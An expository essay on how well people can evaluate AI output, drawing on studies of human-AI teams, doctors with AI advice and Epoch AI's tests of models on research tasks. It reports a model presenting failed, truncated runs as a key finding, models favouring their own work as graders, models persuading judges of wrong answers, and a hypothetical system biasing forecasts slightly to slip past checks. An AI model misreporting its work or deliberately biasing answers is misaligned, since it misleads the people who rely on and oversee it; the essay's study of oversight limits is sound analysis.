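Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The bird experiment fits this. If the people's errors had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right on 95% of the pictures. People with AI reached 90%, so they usually chose well when they disagreed with the AI. For hotel reviews, the same calculation gives 88%, but people with AI got 69% and would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

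These averages mix small gaps with large ones, so they don't show what happens when AI is only slightly ahead. But they are evidence against the idea that being fairly good at a task is enough to evaluate AI adequately. The AI's lead in the second group was sometimes modest, and giving people the final decision still tended to lower accuracy.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for newer, generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples by hand, so the agents may have misread some papers. But the pattern matches the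 earlier one, and the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the job. Gains over people working alone were larger in studies where the AI gave explanations, although explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review. Neither finding shows cause and effect. Studies that included explanations, for example, may have differed in other ways too.

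### What evaluators catch and what they spoil

An evaluator who can overrule an AI system will correct some of its errors and spoil some of its right answers. If the system is right a share a of the time, and the evaluator corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share f of its right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − af.

When the system is right 75% of the time, the evaluator must correct wrong answers at three times the rate at which they spoil right ones to keep accuracy the same. When it is right 95% of the time, the ratio is 19 to one. An evaluator whose judgment stays the same can therefore go from raising accuracy to lowering it as the system improves.

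Recchia and colleagues' experiment provides figures for this formula. They gave 192 people four difficult two-choice questions each and let them question a language model about the answers. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its first answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions where the model's first answer was wrong (about 38%), and wrong on about 100 of the 576 where it was right (about 18%). The ratio of these rates is about two to one, but the participants needed three to one to match the model's accuracy.

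Some of the 72 corrections took little skill. In 20 cases the model gave the right answer when the participant asked again. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from several replies. People can find some errors without knowing the subject, but on average participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also tried showing some participants the model's best argument for each of the two answers before the conversation began. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but less likely to follow the model in general, and it produced no significant gain overall. In a second study, participants could check a model's long answers by searching online, and afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

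An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had a more encouraging result, with people who talked to a model beating both the model alone and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that people's own knowledge probably explained part of the success. Participants could answer the questions they knew and follow the model on the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and it gives them no way to check the answers they take from the model.

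A persuasive system is harder to judge. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which a model argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, and the judges became less accurate. An evaluator who is nearly as good as the system at a task can still be misled this way, because a system could be no better than people at forecasting and still be much better at defending a bad forecast.

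### Doctors with AI advice

Doctors are trained evaluators, so they are a better test than quiz participants. In the trial of 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored only two points higher than those without it, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. However, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the trial didn't establish why access helped so little, and that its margin of error ran from a loss of four points to a gain of eight. The same review describes a trial with 92 doctors who had to decide how to treat patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, though each case took about two minutes longer.

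How the AI presents its advice seems to matter. In the trial of 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way gained 7 to 10 points, and the remaining gap to the AI alone was no longer statistically significant. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports large differences between forms of explanation in a radiology experiment. The AI's standard output added five points to doctors' accuracy, which could have been chance.

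Larger gains are possible when the cases are unfamiliar. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 orthopaedic doctors on 40 cases. After they saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among the less senior doctors and from 59% to 83% among the senior ones. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at each case twice. A doctor who has forgotten a rare disease may also recognise it on seeing its name, which would make the suggestion easier to check than to produce.

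Doctors can also improve on AI's accuracy without recognising its mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because the two make different errors that partly cancel. The benefit comes from pooling independent answers, as when two equally good forecasters average their probabilities. Pooling helps as long as people's errors differ from the machine's, even if the machine is somewhat better.

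Pooling forecasts helps against unintentional mistakes, and people can use large disagreements to decide which cases to check again. Pooling gives less protection against a system that deliberately biases its answers slightly, because its forecasts would stay within the ordinary range of disagreement.

All these medical studies used cases whose answers the researchers already knew. A hospital evaluating its own AI adviser often has to wait to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and may never learn what a different treatment would have done.

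### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Research is harder to score than a diagnosis, because people have to judge whether a question was worth asking and whether a report found the important result. Epoch AI gave AI models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

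*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that an earlier round, in October, used 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one of the failures. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who didn't know how such experiments work could easily have believed it.

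Epoch AI's staff caught this error because they were better at the task than the model. The test therefore fits the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, where people improved the result when they were better at the task than the AI. It shows that human evaluation works now for this kind of research, but not that human evaluation will still work when the models are as good as the staff.

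The models were poor judges of the same work. In the November round they preferred their own output to better work by people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, which found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more biased. This bias is a problem if evaluation is left to AI once people fall behind. It matters less for Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion of using simpler systems to watch more capable ones, because the simpler system would be judging another system's work, though it may share some of that system's faults.

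The choice of question may be the part of research that people find hardest to evaluate. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, a political science study, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. A competent reader can often see a flaw in a study's design, but it may take years of further research to learn whether a question was worth asking. If models improve at choosing questions, people may therefore be slow to find out.

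### Size of the gap and ease of checking

A field can have a small or large gap between people and AI, and its results can be easy or hard to check. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | A basic chart | A forecast of what a new policy would cause |
| Large gap | A computer-checked proof | A single move suggested by a chess program |

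Epoch AI dropped basic charts from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one at the first attempt. Its staff can make such charts too, and can check one against the data in a minute. Human evaluation is adequate here, but it would remain so if the AI became much better at drawing charts, because checking them would be just as easy.

OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, that runs to 1,147 pages in its written form. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People can know that such a proof is valid without being able to find it themselves or even follow all of it. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means,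 which takes expertise, but far less than writing the proof.

In chess, the difficulty of checking a program depends on what people want to know. Anyone can see who won a game, but a club player who gets a surprising suggestion from a program can't tell whether it is the best move or one that loses slowly. The player can check it with a second program, since several strong ones are available and nothing in their design rewards deception. A company with one far superior AI adviser might have no comparable second opinion, and it can't replay its decisions to test the alternatives.

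When the gap in policy forecasting is small, people can make their own forecast, compare it with the AI's, and act on their own if they have doubts. Unlike the chess player, they lose little on average by doing so. But they still can't tell from one forecast, or even a few dozen, whether the AI is wrong or biased. A small gap therefore helps people do without the AI more than it helps them supervise it.

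That option also depends on people keeping up their skill. Harford points out that forecasting is valuable partly for the thinking it requires, and someone who only asks an AI for the number misses that. Alexander says hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, while an AI system can answer almost at once. An organisation that wants to be able to refuse the AI's advice would have to keep paying people for forecasts that are no better on average than the AI's.
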